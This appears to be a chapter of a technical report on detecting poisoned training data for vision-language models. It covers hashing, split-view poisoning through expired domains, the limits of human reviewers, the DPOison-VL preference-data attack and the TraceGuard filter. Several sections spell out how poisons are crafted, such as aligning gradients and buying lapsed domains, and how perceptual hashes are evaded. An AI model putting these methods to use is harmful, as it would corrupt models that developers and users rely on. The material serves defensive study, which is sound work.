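An exact hash, also called a cryptographic hash, depends on every byte of a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing one pixel by a single step produces a completely different 256-bit string. Two files with the same SHA-256 hash are identical for practical purposes.

A perceptual hash depends on an image's rough appearance, so it stays nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the image. Examples are the open-source program pHash, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and PDQ, which Meta released in 2019 and based largely on pHash.

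A learned hash comes from a neural network that its makers trained to give copies of an image similar outputs. Apple's NeuralHash outputs 96 bits. SSCD, a model for detecting copied images, outputs a vector instead, which is often called a copy-detection embedding. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, write the matching rule for both sorts of output as

match if s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ

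where r is a reference image, q is the image in question, f is the hash, s measures how similar two hashes are, and τ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

| Kind | Examples | Hash after recompression | Hash after a change of up to 8/255 per pixel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | SHA-256, MD5 | Completely different | Completely different |
| Perceptual | pHash, PDQ, PhotoDNA | Nearly the same | Probably nearly the same |
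| Learned | NeuralHash, SSCD | Nearly the same | Harder to predict, because the network may respond to the perturbation |

### How pHash works

The usual version of pHash produces 64 bits in five steps:

1. Convert the image to greyscale and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the small image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine detail. Each pattern gets a number for its strength.
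3. Keep only the numbers for the 64 broadest patterns.
4. Find the median of these 64 numbers.
5. Write 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.

If there were only four numbers, say 40, −12, 7 and −3, the median would be 2 and the bits would be 1010. Recompressing the image might change the numbers to 39, −11, 8 and −4, which give the same bits. Recompression mostly affects fine detail, which pHash has already discarded.

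To compare two images, a program counts the bits that differ between their hashes. This count is called the Hamming distance, and the program usually divides it by the length of the hash. The invented example below uses 16 bits instead of 64.

| Image | Hash | Bits that differ from the reference | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference photo | 1011 0010 1100 0101 | | |
| Recompressed copy | 1011 0110 1100 0101 | 1 | 0.06 |
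| Unrelated photo | 0011 1010 0101 1100 | 6 | 0.38 |

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, base their thresholds on earlier measurements, in which many ordinary edits changed less than 10% of a hash's bits and most pairs of different images differed in more than 30%. With a threshold of 10%, the copy in the table matches the reference and the unrelated photo doesn't. That threshold allows up to 6 differing bits in a 64-bit hash and up to 25 in PDQ's 256-bit hash.

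The perturbation in the meal photo should barely affect its pHash. If the photo is 320 pixels square, each pixel of the shrunken version is the average of about 100 original pixels. Random changes of plus or minus 8 would typically shift that average by less than 1. An attacker's changes aren't random, so the shift could be larger, but it can't be more than 8 out of 255.

### Why neither a match nor a mismatch reveals a poison

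Suppose a developer compares the perceptual hash of the meal photo with the hashes of other images. If the clean version is among them, the two hashes match, and the developer learns that the images are copies of one photo. The match doesn't show that someone altered one of them, because the hash is designed not to change with such small edits.

An exact hash changes when the photo is altered, so the altered photo looks like a new image, as most images in a dataset do. The same happens with a learned hash if the perturbation shifts its output far enough. The statue photo gives the same results because the comparison doesn't include the caption "cat".

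A more sensitive hash therefore doesn't solve the problem, because the developer still needs to know what the image looked like before. If they have a trusted original, they can subtract one set of pixels from the other without a hash. Recompression also leaves small differences all over an image, so it can be hard to tell which differences are malicious, but in practice this hardly matters because the developer can train on the original.

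### Matching against a list of known bad images

Hash lists work well for images that somebody has already identified. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, they found the images with perceptual and cryptographic hashes and by analysing the images themselves. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, later removed links with the help of hash lists from partners including the Internet Watch Foundation, and released a cleaned version (LAION, 2024).

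Poisoned images rarely appear on such lists, because an attacker makes new ones for each attack. But if a defender does identify the meal photo, they can use its exact hash to find identical files in every other collection that includes the same source. The method fails if someone recompresses the file, and Wu and colleagues' tests of JPEG compression showed that the recompressed picture may still be harmful.

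A perceptual hash would find recompressed copies of the poisoned statue photo, but it would also match the clean original. A developer who blocked every match could remove that harmless photo from every dataset. This problem doesn't arise with abuse images, since the original is as unwanted as any altered copy.

### Removing duplicates

Developers remove duplicates to save computation and to keep test images out of the training set. *HarmTrace* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 10,662 internet memes, uses pixel hashes to find exact copies and perceptual hashes to find possible near-copies, which a person then reviews. It puts confirmed near-copies in the same split and keeps memes that share a template but have different words or pictures. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) records an MD5 hash of each file in its ultrasound collection,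 partly to spot duplicates across datasets.

Near-duplicate search does little against poisons because they usually aren't copies of one another. Xu and colleagues made each Shadowcast poison from a different photo, so a set of 50 shows 50 different meals. Wu and colleagues likewise altered many different pictures for each subject, so a near-duplicate search would keep the poisons from both studies.

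A poisoned image's only near-duplicate may be its clean original. Shadowcast's meal images came from an image search, so some of the originals could easily be in the same dataset. Suppose the originals of 10 of the 50 poisons are, and the developer keeps one image from each pair at random. On average, that removes 5 poisons and 5 clean originals. The 45 remaining poisons are still more than Shadowcast's wrong-label attacks needed.

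The choice of which near-duplicate to keep may also favour the poisoned copy. Some developers keep the larger file, and an altered copy can easily be larger, because noise compresses badly and an attacker has a reason to avoid lossy compression.

Removing duplicates helps against attacks that repeat one picture. For example, the birthday-cake picture that acted as an accidental backdoor in CC3M probably would not have done so if only one copy had been left.

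Near-duplicates could be more useful if developers compared them before deleting any. If both versions of the statue photo are in a dataset, a captioner may describe one as a statue and the other as a cat. Both versions of the meal photo may get a truthful caption, but the targeted encoder would give one vectors like a salad's and the other vectors like a hamburger's. A developer could therefore look for pairs that pHash matches but the encoder encodes very differently. The search wouldn't show which picture was altered, but the developer could discard both. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, and crops or other ordinary edits might cause many false alarms.

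### Comparing a copy with a trusted original

*Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on the training data of image classifiers, recommends keeping a canonical copy of the dataset and comparing exact hashes. If a file's SHA-256 hash differs from the canonical one, the file has changed. This check catches even tiny perturbations to the meal photo and the statue photo, provided the attacker altered them after the developer made the canonical copy. If the canonical copy already contained the poisoned photos, the hashes will match and the check will miss them.

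The paper warns against weaker hashes such as MD5, because an attacker might pad a poisoned file until its hash matches the original's. The publicly known attacks on MD5 produce two new files with the same hash, but they can't practically match a file that somebody else made. The risk is therefore greatest when the attacker also supplied the original. MD5 is adequate for finding corrupted downloads, and the ultrasound collection also uses it for that.

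Most scraped images have no canonical copy, and neither do most photos from chatbot users. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues suggest in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that a developer could trust a web image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to alter the image on enough of those sites, but the rule would also discard any legitimate image that appears on only one site. Carlini and colleagues leave the details to future work.

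### Web addresses that return a different image later

Carlini and colleagues also studied a case in which exact hashes solve the problem almost completely, but with a serious drawback. Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. Maintainers do this because of the size of the data, privacy concerns and copyright. LAION-5B is such a list, and its images would take up several hundred terabytes.

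The public list of image addresses and captions stays fixed, but the websites it points to can change. A domain name is rented, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can register it. The new owner controls what every address on that domain returns, so the maintainers may have seen a photo of an apple where later users download something else. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The attacker can't change the captions, but can read them in the list and pick domains with suitable ones.

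They checked the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, released that year, to 6.48% in PubFig, a set of celebrity photos from 2010. Buying enough domains to control 0.01% of any of the datasets cost at most $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because some domains had expired during the almost one year it took to collect them.

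The attack only affects people who download the images after the swap. To find out whether anyone was still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, and if those images made up at least half of its requests there. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error to every request, so they poisoned nobody's data.

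To measure the possible damage, the researchers altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model, not a VLM, on it. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they took 1,000 captions that contained the word and whose images were hosted on domains for sale, and replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. The trained model mislabeled that picture for 60% of the target words. In a similar test, they made harmless pictures trigger a filter for indecent images 90% of the time.

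Each attack used 1,000 copies of a single picture, so a developer who removed duplicate images after downloading would probably have reduced them to one. But developers often remove duplicates before downloading. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), the makers of CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, removed duplicate addresses and captions before they downloaded any images. That step couldn't catch images swapped in after the list came out.

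The meal photo could enter a dataset the same way. An attacker could buy a domain that hosts a real photo of a healthy meal and serve the same photo with altered pixels. The list would then pair an accurate caption with a poisoned image, although a plain caption might have a weak effect. If the photo showed a statue instead, the attacker would rely on a developer re-captioning the images, since the caption in the list would still say "statue".

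### What exact hashes fix, and what they reject

Carlini and colleagues recommend that maintainers publish a SHA-256 hash of each image along with its address. The user's software hashes each downloaded image and discards it if the hash doesn't match the published one. This stops every swap made after the maintainers computed the hash, including one that changes a single pixel.

The hash check also discards every image that a website has re-encoded, resized, cropped or replaced with a sharper version. Carlini and colleagues measured this on CC3M, for which they had the original files from 2018. Of the 3.3 million original addresses, 2.9 million still returned an image in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those images matched the original hash. The check would reject the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what a user could still download. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that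 for some datasets about half of the images would no longer match after a year.

Nearly all of these changes were probably harmless. Carlini and colleagues used perceptual similarity to look for domains in CC3M whose images and owners had both changed. Among domains with more than 10 images, they found one, and its new owner was showing adverts. In LAION-400M, the images at 175 million addresses had changed within about five months of release, and 183 million within nine. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains and found nothing malicious.

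A perceptual hash would accept the re-encoded images. COYO-700M came with pHash values for this purpose, but Carlini and colleagues argue that they wouldn't meaningfully stop an attack, because an attacker can prepare a picture whose perceptual hash matches the original's. The meal photo and the statue photo should pass the check even without that preparation, because each is a slightly altered copy of the picture that belongs at the address.

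A developer could accept a changed image unless the domain has also changed hands, which combines the two signs that Carlini and colleagues searched for. This would keep most of the 1.8 million images in CC3M and stop an attacker who buys expired domains. It wouldn't stop one who breaks into a website or owned it from the start.

### Checks since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, published SHA-256 hashes of the images. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged, an option to check the hashes. LAION, whose earlier hashes had covered only the address and caption, made the new ones optional because many users would rather keep images that fail the check.

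Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older face photo datasets, included hashes, although PubFig added them only in a later version. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset. Only one script per dataset could verify the hashes, and the PubFig script required a separate step to do it.

*DataComp* (2023), the project that produced CommonPool, includes a SHA-256 hash for each image in its index, described as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, half a million of them in October 2024.

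New pipelines still fetch images from old lists. *Theia* (2026) describes one that downloaded 100,000 images from Incidents1M, a collection of labelled disaster and accident photos, for a model to caption. The program rejects partial downloads and error pages served in place of images, and replaces each dead link with another from the remaining 1.7 million. However, if somebody had replaced the original image with a different, intact one, it would pass these checks and get a new caption.

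Some projects avoid the problem by distributing the images themselves. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) archives all of its images, which is possible because they are understood to be in the public domain. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset for detecting dog droppings, uses content-addressed storage, which computes the identifier of a file or dataset from its contents. If the contents change, so does the identifier, and a user who requests the old identifier can't receive the new version by mistake.

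In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and its partners published *AI Data Security*. According to BABL AI's *NSA, CISA, and Allies Release Joint Guidance on Securing Data for AI*, it also recommends hash checks and regular re-scraping by dataset maintainers. Re-scraping reduces harmless mismatches because the hashes are newer. But if an attacker has already swapped an image, the maintainer will hash the poisoned version and vouch for it, unless they compare it with the old version first.

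Text datasets have the same problem. *RefinedGAW* (2026) presents a collection of German academic web pages that depends on live addresses, and reports an August 2026 test of how much of it people could still recover. The test counted documents as recovered under increasingly strict standards, including a similarity of at least 0.8 between sets of five-word sequences and an exact text match. The looser of these two resembles a perceptual hash in that it tolerates small changes, so it would accept a page with a single altered sentence.

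### How easily attackers can change a perceptual hash

Researchers disagree about how well perceptual hashes resist deliberate attacks. Madden and colleagues tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash on 100 images and concluded that all three are notably robust. Their attackers could see the hash of any image they submitted, but not the program's internals. The test also limited visible distortion and allowed only about 5,000 queries per image.

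| Hash | Length in bits | Highest success at making a copy look unrelated | Highest success at imitating another image's hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PhotoDNA | 1,152 | 92% | 0% |
| NeuralHash | 96 | 28% | 0% |
| PDQ | 256 | 1% | 0% |

The 92% for PhotoDNA is hard to reconcile with their conclusion. When they randomly flipped a tenth of the hash bits as a defence, PhotoDNA's figure fell to 27% and NeuralHash's fell from 28% to 2%.

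Earlier studies had reported much higher success rates, including 73% against PDQ, but with up to 8 million queries per image. Others had imitated a chosen hash, but with more distortion and a looser definition of a match. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much effort and visible damage to allow an attacker. Query limits do little to stop an attacker when a dataset builder uses pHash, because the program is open source and the attacker can run it locally without limit.

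Sun and colleagues, writing in August 2026, still consider learned hashes vulnerable. They tested eight, including NeuralHash and SSCD. Attackers with full knowledge of the hash made a copy evade matching 98.6% of the time on average, and attackers without access to the model's internals did so 20.6% of the time. Against NeuralHash, attackers without that access succeeded 35.2% of the time. This is close to Madden and colleagues' 28%, so the two teams differ more in their conclusions than in that measurement.

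Their defence, DualShield, compares slightly noisy versions of the two images many times and takes the majority verdict. It also adds a small protective change to each reference image before its owner publishes it. Together, these measures reduced average success rates to 11.8% for attackers with full knowledge and 1.3% for those without access. As a side effect, ordinary edits such as cropping and rotation prevented a match 23.6% of the time with SSCD, up from 0.5%.

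A dataset builder can't make the protective change because other people have already published the images. Without that change, the attacks still succeeded 43.8% and 18.0% of the time. A more resistant hash would help a developer find copies of a known bad image. It wouldn't expose the altered meal photo, because a hash that resists small pixel changes is even more likely to match that photo with the clean one.

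## Human annotators and human reviewers

Pixel changes that fool a vision encoder rarely fool a person. Anyone who looks at the statue photo sees a statue, whatever the captioner wrote about it. People already work on these datasets as annotators, who write captions, choose pictures and rank answers, and as reviewers, who check existing records. They may catch altered images that encoder-based checks miss, but an attacker can get past both groups.

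### Annotators who write the text

Some dataset builders ask annotators to speak instead of type. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), which presents a family of open VLMs and their training data, annotators described 712,000 images aloud and software transcribed their speech. For *DenseAnnotate* (2025), more than 1,000 annotators talked about pictures and 3D scenes while marking the part they were describing. Speaking makes it harder to paste in a chatbot's answer, although an annotator can still read one out.

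Typed text is easier to fake with a language model. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) repeated a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. They used keystrokes and a classifier for model-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is weak evidence of how many image annotators do the same today, because it is three years old and summarising is an easy task to hand to a model.

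Spoken annotations don't prove that a person did the work either. *Spoken Moments* (2021), a collection of spoken video descriptions, reports that bots replayed recorded audio. Its software therefore required at least three seconds of audio and a unique transcript of at least five words. These rules block replayed clips, but probably not a synthetic voice that reads a new caption each time.

A well-meaning but lazy annotator can let the statue photo through by asking a VLM to describe it. If the VLM uses the encoder that the attacker targeted, it describes a cat, and the annotator submits the text as their own. The developer then records the VLM's mistake as human work, which they are least likely to check.

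What a dishonest annotator can do depends on who picks the images. If the project assigns them, the annotator controls only the text and has to write something false, which a second person could catch. If annotators supply their own images, a dishonest one can submit the meal photo with a truthful description. No public record seems to exist of anyone deliberately poisoning image data through a paid or volunteer labelling job. The bots and the borrowed text were probably attempts to earn money with less work, not sabotage.

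Spreading the work over many people limits how much any one of them can influence a dataset. The *DenseAnnotate* collection has about 29,700 captions, or fewer than 30 per annotator on average. But other pipelines use language models to generate more examples from what annotators produce. For *Molmo and PixMo*, a language model wrote 214,000 question-answer pairs from the captions of 165,000 images, without seeing the images. In another subset, a language model answered annotators' questions using text-recognition output and captions from a model trained on annotators' spoken descriptions of images. A slanted description could therefore influence answers about images the annotator never saw.

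### When every ranking is correct

Annotators also rank answers, and the developer trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. *DPOison-VL* (October 2026) poisons this kind of data without any incorrect rankings.

One poisoned record pairs a picture of a green traffic light with a question about its colour. The preferred answer is green and the rejected answer is red. An honest annotator would approve both the answers and the ranking, and only the pixels have changed, by at most 8/255. After training on enough of these records, the model identifies the light in an ordinary photo of a red light as green.

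The attack targets DPO, a common method for training on ranked pairs. For an image I, a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ(β · m), where m = log [π(y⁺ | I, x) / π_ref(y⁺ | I, x)] − log [π(y⁻ | I, x) / π_ref(y⁻ | I, x)]

The symbols have the same meanings as in the KTO loss for upvotes and downvotes, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Each record changes the model's weights in a direction given by the gradient of this loss, and the gradient depends on the pixels. The attacker calculates two gradients:

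- g_p is the gradient of the training loss on the poisoned records.
- g_t is the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer on clean pictures of red lights.

A training step with a small step size η subtracts η g_p from the weights, which changes that preference by roughly −η (g_t · g_p). The attacker therefore adjusts the pixels to maximise the cosine similarity of g_t and g_p. Each step that teaches the model that green lights are green then also makes it less likely to call a red light red. Finally, the attacker estimates how far each altered candidate would shift the preference and submits only the strongest.

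This requires more access than the meal photo did. The attacker needs the full weights of the model the developer will start from, not just its encoder, and has to contribute whole records, including both answers. The first condition is easy to meet for open-weight models. The attacker can't alter the other training data or the training process.

The researchers mixed poisoned pairs into 12,283 clean ones, so a poisoning rate of 2% means about 246 poisoned pairs and 5% about 614. The table shows the share of new, unaltered pictures for which Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open VLM, gave the attacker's answer.

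| What the attacker contributes | Trump called Biden (2% poisons) | Red car called blue (5%) | Red light called green (2%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Correct rankings, random pixel changes | 2.5% | 0% | 1% |
| Correct rankings, pixels that imitate the other subject's vectors | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct rankings, DPOison-VL pixels | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Wrong rankings, unaltered pictures | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

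Correct rankings with suitably altered pixels poisoned the model about as well as wrong rankings, which a reviewer would reject at a glance. Imitating another subject's vectors, the method Xu and colleagues used to make the meal photo, worked badly on preference data. The poisoned model still called green lights green 97.2% of the time, and its scores on two general tests barely changed.

The method also taught models to call junk food healthy. With 2% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded 97% of the time on Qwen3-VL-2B, 87% on the 8-billion-parameter version, and 48.5% on InternVL3.5-8B, a VLM from another developer. The attack was weaker but still worked without the target model's weights. Poisons made on Qwen3-VL-2B and used to train three other models succeeded 41% to 59% of the time on traffic lights and 12.5% to 20.5% on two other tasks. Of three filters that look for images with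 unusual neighbours, the best did little better than chance. At a setting where random deletion would catch 10% of the poisons, it caught 12.9% and the other two caught less than 1%.

No one in these experiments tried to spot the altered pictures. The evidence that people would miss them comes from image-similarity scores and from GPT-6 Luna, a commercial model that judged whether each picture had kept its meaning. The typical pixel value changed by about 5 out of 255, which might show as faint grain in a clear sky. Repetition may be a better clue, because the 614 car pairs came from at most 232 pictures. A reviewer who read them together might wonder why there were so many questions about blue cars.

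### What people notice

*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) tested whether people notice poisoned images, although in training data for text-to-image models. The attack hides a logo in existing images by repainting a small area in each image's own style. A model trained on these images starts to generate the logo even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Participants reviewed 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, and 25 originals, taken from a Midjourney collection and a set of tarot cards. They judged whether each picture was suitable for training and could mark it as manipulated. They appear to have rejected 0.52% of the poisoned Midjourney pictures and 1.50% of the poisoned tarot cards, compared with 0.74% and 0.97% of the originals. They easily caught a cruder version with logos pasted in random places, so they were looking with some care. The paper's main text doesn't give the number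 of participants, and a few answers could shift rates this small.

GPT-4o judged the pictures by the same criteria. It rejected about 6.2% of the poisoned ones, slightly more than people did, but it rejected the clean originals at nearly the same rate. Deleting everything it rejected would therefore barely change the proportion of poisoned pictures in a dataset.

When the researchers showed people the logo and asked whether it appeared in the poisoned generator's output, people found it. The reviewers of the training pictures had missed it, even with 25 copies in front of them, because they didn't know what to look for. A reviewer of the meal photo has a harder job because there is no object to find.

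Xu and colleagues describe their poisons as undetectable by human inspection, but their human evaluation measured how persuasive the trained models were, not whether people could spot the poisoned examples. Eleven participants completed 18 surveys, each with 30 answers from a clean or poisoned model about ordinary pictures of junk food or children playing video games. They judged whether each answer made the attacker's claim, how coherent it was and how well it fitted the picture. Xu and colleagues base their claim about detection on the small perturbation budget and on printed examples that they call almost indistinguishable from the originals.

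### Fifty poisons in a million

Nobody can look at every record in a large dataset, so a developer would more likely run an automatic filter and have people review what it flags. Suppose a dataset has a million examples, 50 of them poisoned, and the filter has 98.4% recall and a 5.4% false positive rate, the averages Li and colleagues report for TraceGuard over their 19 attacks.

| | Poisoned | Clean |
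| --- | --- | --- |
| In the dataset | 50 | 999,950 |
| Flagged by the filter | about 49 | about 54,000 |
| Left unflagged | about 1 | about 946,000 |

Only about one flagged example in 1,100 is poisoned. At 30 seconds each, reviewing the flagged examples takes roughly 450 hours, or a little over a week for ten people. At $20 an hour, the review would cost about $9,000, which a company training a large model can easily afford. Thirty seconds may be optimistic, though, because participants in the *Shadowcast* evaluation needed 25 to 30 minutes for 30 answers. At that speed, the review would take 750 to 900 hours. For the 24.3 million examples in *FineVision*, the same filter would leave about 10,900 hours of review, even at 30 seconds each.

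Review could work well for the statue photo. The reviewer sees a statue, reads "cat" and rejects the record, and the developer gets back nearly all of the 54,000 clean examples. The main difficulty is staying alert, because a reviewer would see one poisoned example in about nine hours of work.

For the meal photo, the review undoes the filter's work. The picture looks normal and the text is true, so the reviewer clears it. The effect on the odds that a flagged example is poisoned is

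odds after clearance = odds before × P(cleared | poisoned) / P(cleared | clean)

If reviewers clear about 99% of both poisoned and clean examples, as the participants in the logo study did, the ratio is about 1 and their approval is no evidence that an example is clean. After 450 hours of review, about 49 of the 50 poisoned examples are back in the dataset. Deleting every flagged example without review would have left about one poisoned example and removed 5.4% of the clean data, which a developer with a million examples could probably spare.

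Both calculations assume that the filter still works when poisons are this rare. Some of the attacks in Li and colleagues' comparison used far higher poisoning rates, up to half of the dataset for TokenSwap. Even the smallest Shadowcast test, with 5 poisons among 3,500 clean examples, had a rate almost 30 times as high as 50 in a million. If recall fell to 50% at this rarity, reviewers would still work about 450 hours but could find at most 25 poisons. TraceGuard also flags examples in datasets that contain no poisons, so a long review queue isn't evidence of an attack.

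It is also unclear whether 50 poisoned examples in a million would do any harm. Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share of the data, but their experiments used text-only models and about 10,000 examples.

### Giving reviewers something to see

A reviewer can reject the meal photo only if something on the screen looks wrong. One option is to show, beside the record's text, a second caption written by a VLM that uses the same encoder as the model being trained. If that caption describes a hamburger and fries, the reviewer can see the mismatch without any expertise. Unlike a program that only compares the two texts, a reviewer who sees the picture can tell an ordinary captioning error, such as a dog mistaken for a sheep, from a suspicious one, such as a salad mistaken for a hamburger.

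*Vis-Poison* (2026) suggests that a second caption can miss small edits, although it studied models that look up images while answering a question, not training data. The attack changes small details that serve as evidence for an answer. A checker run on GPT-5.4's captions of the poisoned images blocked 22.78% of the images, and TruFor, a tool for detecting edited photos, blocked 3.89%. The captions mostly covered the general content of a picture and left out the altered detail. A second caption should therefore help most when the perturbation changes the apparent subject, as in the meal photo. It is unknown whether a second caption would expose a DPOison-VL picture, because that attack targets the training gradient rather than the caption.

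Reviewers could also see a version of the picture with the perturbation removed. Purification is slow, but at the speed Wu and colleagues measured, 54,000 flagged pictures would take about 675 hours on one older graphics card, or under three days on ten. The screen could also show the difference between the two versions, magnified to make it easy to see. Multiplying by 16, for example, turns a change of 8 in a pixel value into 128. But purification also removes real detail, so hair, leaves and small print would show up in the difference for unpoisoned photos too, and reviewers would need practice with known examples. An attacker who has prepared for purification may leave little difference to see.

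Grouping the records might help without any image processing. In the logo study, GPT-4o could find the repeated logo when the researchers showed it several pictures at once and asked about the whole set. After finding the logo in one picture, it kept finding it in later ones. Reviewers could similarly sort flagged records by subject or contributor and read each group together. For example, 49 paragraphs about the vitamins in a salad, all from accounts opened in the same week, would merit a closer look even if each paragraph seemed unremarkable by itself.

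A developer can measure how well reviewers catch poisoned examples before relying on them. Adding 100 poisoned examples of its own to the queue adds about 50 minutes of reviewing time, and the share that reviewers reject estimates their recall. If they approve nearly all of these test examples, the developer should not let them release flagged records just because the records look fine.

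## Comparing examples across the whole dataset

Text filters, matching scores, auditors and human reviewers mostly check one record at a time, which assumes that a poisoned record has something wrong with it. The meal photo doesn't fit that assumption, because its text is true and its picture looks normal.

Li and colleagues reason that a few dozen poisoned examples must all push a model in the same direction to change it, because the model also trains on thousands of clean examples. TraceGuard, which they released as a preprint in September 2026, searches the whole dataset for relationships that such a group would create.

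### What a group of poisons has to share

Whether two records push the model the same way depends on their gradients. For one layer of the model, the agreement between the gradients of records i and j is

gᵢ · gⱼ = (hᵢ · hⱼ) × (δᵢ · δⱼ)

where h is what the layer receives for a record and δ is the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. Two records reinforce each other when the layer receives similar inputs for both and training pushes its output the same way for both. The meal photo and another altered salad photo do this, since both supply burger-like vectors and both come with text about nutrition. Honest records about a dog and a bar chart mostly don't.

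An attacker can make each poisoned example look ordinary, but making their gradients point in different directions would weaken the attack. Li and colleagues therefore expect the poisoned examples' shared influence on the model to be harder to hide than an odd picture or caption.

The argument is weakest where it moves from gradients to something a defender can measure. A defender has neither h nor δ before training, so TraceGuard substitutes vectors from a public encoder, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that records with similar gradients will stand out in those vectors. Li and colleagues call this an empirical prediction and tested it in two ways. First, they strengthened five attacks without adding poisons, and the poisons moved further from the clean data on TraceGuard's features. Second, they compared the features with estimates of each record's influence on training. The correlations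 reached 0.76 for BadCLIP but only 0.26 for Text-Guided Backdoor, although TraceGuard stopped both attacks.

The 19 attacks don't include *DPOison-VL*, which would be a harder test because its attacker aligns the gradients directly and doesn't need one picture's vectors to resemble another's.

### The six features

TraceGuard first turns every picture and text into vectors with CLIP ViT-B/32, whose weights stay frozen. For each record, it finds the 10 most similar pictures and the 10 most similar texts. It then computes six numbers:

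- **Neighbour Support, image to text:** how similar the record's text is to the texts that accompany similar pictures.
- **Neighbour Support, text to image:** how similar the record's picture is to the pictures that accompany similar texts.
- **Image-Text Support Gap:** how much similarity disappears on moving from a record's neighbours on one side to the same neighbours on the other.
- **Neighbour Disagreement:** whether moving to a similar picture and then to a similar text leads to the same records as moving in the opposite order.
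- **Text-Span Frequency:** how common the record's most common phrase is, which is the repeated-phrase measure that caught some backdoors earlier.
- **Text-Span Erasure Gain:** how much the image-to-text support rises if one phrase is missing from the text.

The formula for image-to-text Neighbour Support is

support(i) = (1/k) Σⱼ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where v is a text vector scaled to length 1, and j runs over the k records whose pictures are most similar to picture i. Low support is suspicious.

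### The meal photo in a set of five

Take a dataset of three burger photos, one honest salad photo and the meal photo, all with accurate text. Assume that the encoder gives the meal photo burger-like vectors. These similarities are invented:

| Pair | Similarity of pictures | Similarity of texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two burgers | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Meal photo and any burger | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Honest salad and any burger | 0.3 | 0.2 |
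| Honest salad and meal photo | 0.4 | 0.8 |

With k = 2, the pictures nearest to the meal photo are two burgers. Its text has a similarity of 0.2 to each of theirs, so its support is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The pictures nearest to the honest salad are the meal photo and a burger, which gives (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5. Each burger's nearest pictures are the other two burgers, which gives 0.8. The same arithmetic produces the other columns:

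| Example | Support, image to text | Support, text to image | Support Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meal photo | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Honest salad | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Each burger | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Image-to-text support identifies the meal photo, but text-to-image support is lowest for the honest salad, because it is the only real salad and the text closest to its own belongs to the poison. The gap separates the two better, because the meal photo is close to its neighbours' pictures (0.8) but far from their texts (0.2), while the salad has no close neighbours among the pictures.

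The pattern was similar on real data. At a cut-off that flagged 5% of clean examples, image-to-text support caught 17% of the Shadowcast poisons, text-to-image support caught 6%, the gap caught 70%, and Neighbour Disagreement caught 90%.

Like an auditor, these measures would miss the meal photo if their encoder ignored the perturbation.

### From six numbers to a list of deletions

TraceGuard has to decide both which records to delete and how many.

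1. It ranks all the records on each feature and converts the ranks to percentiles.
2. It combines these into five rankings. One merges the two directions of Neighbour Support, and one uses Neighbour Disagreement alone. Two others pair Erasure Gain with Span Frequency and with the Support Gap, and use whichever percentile is higher. The last uses a record's highest percentile on any feature.
3. It counts how many of the five rankings place each record in their top 10%.
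4. It picks the ranking whose top records have the highest counts, and decides how far down that ranking to cut.

To choose the cut, TraceGuard tries 11 fractions of the dataset from 1% to 70%. For each fraction p, it calculates the contrast c, which is the average count above the cut minus the average count below it. Among fractions with a contrast of at least 1, it chooses the one that maximises

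p × (c − 2)

For example, if the top 5% has a contrast of 3.2 and the top 20% has a contrast of 2.1, their scores are 0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so TraceGuard would select the top 5%.

It then tries to improve on this selection. It looks for a phrase that recurs among the selected records but is uncommon in the dataset, and forms an alternative set from every record containing it, including records below the cut. It can also use several rarer phrases if together they cover enough of the selection. If no phrase qualifies, it checks whether a feature's values drop sharply just below a small top group. Finally, it deletes the alternative set with the highest contrast, or the original selection if no alternative qualifies.

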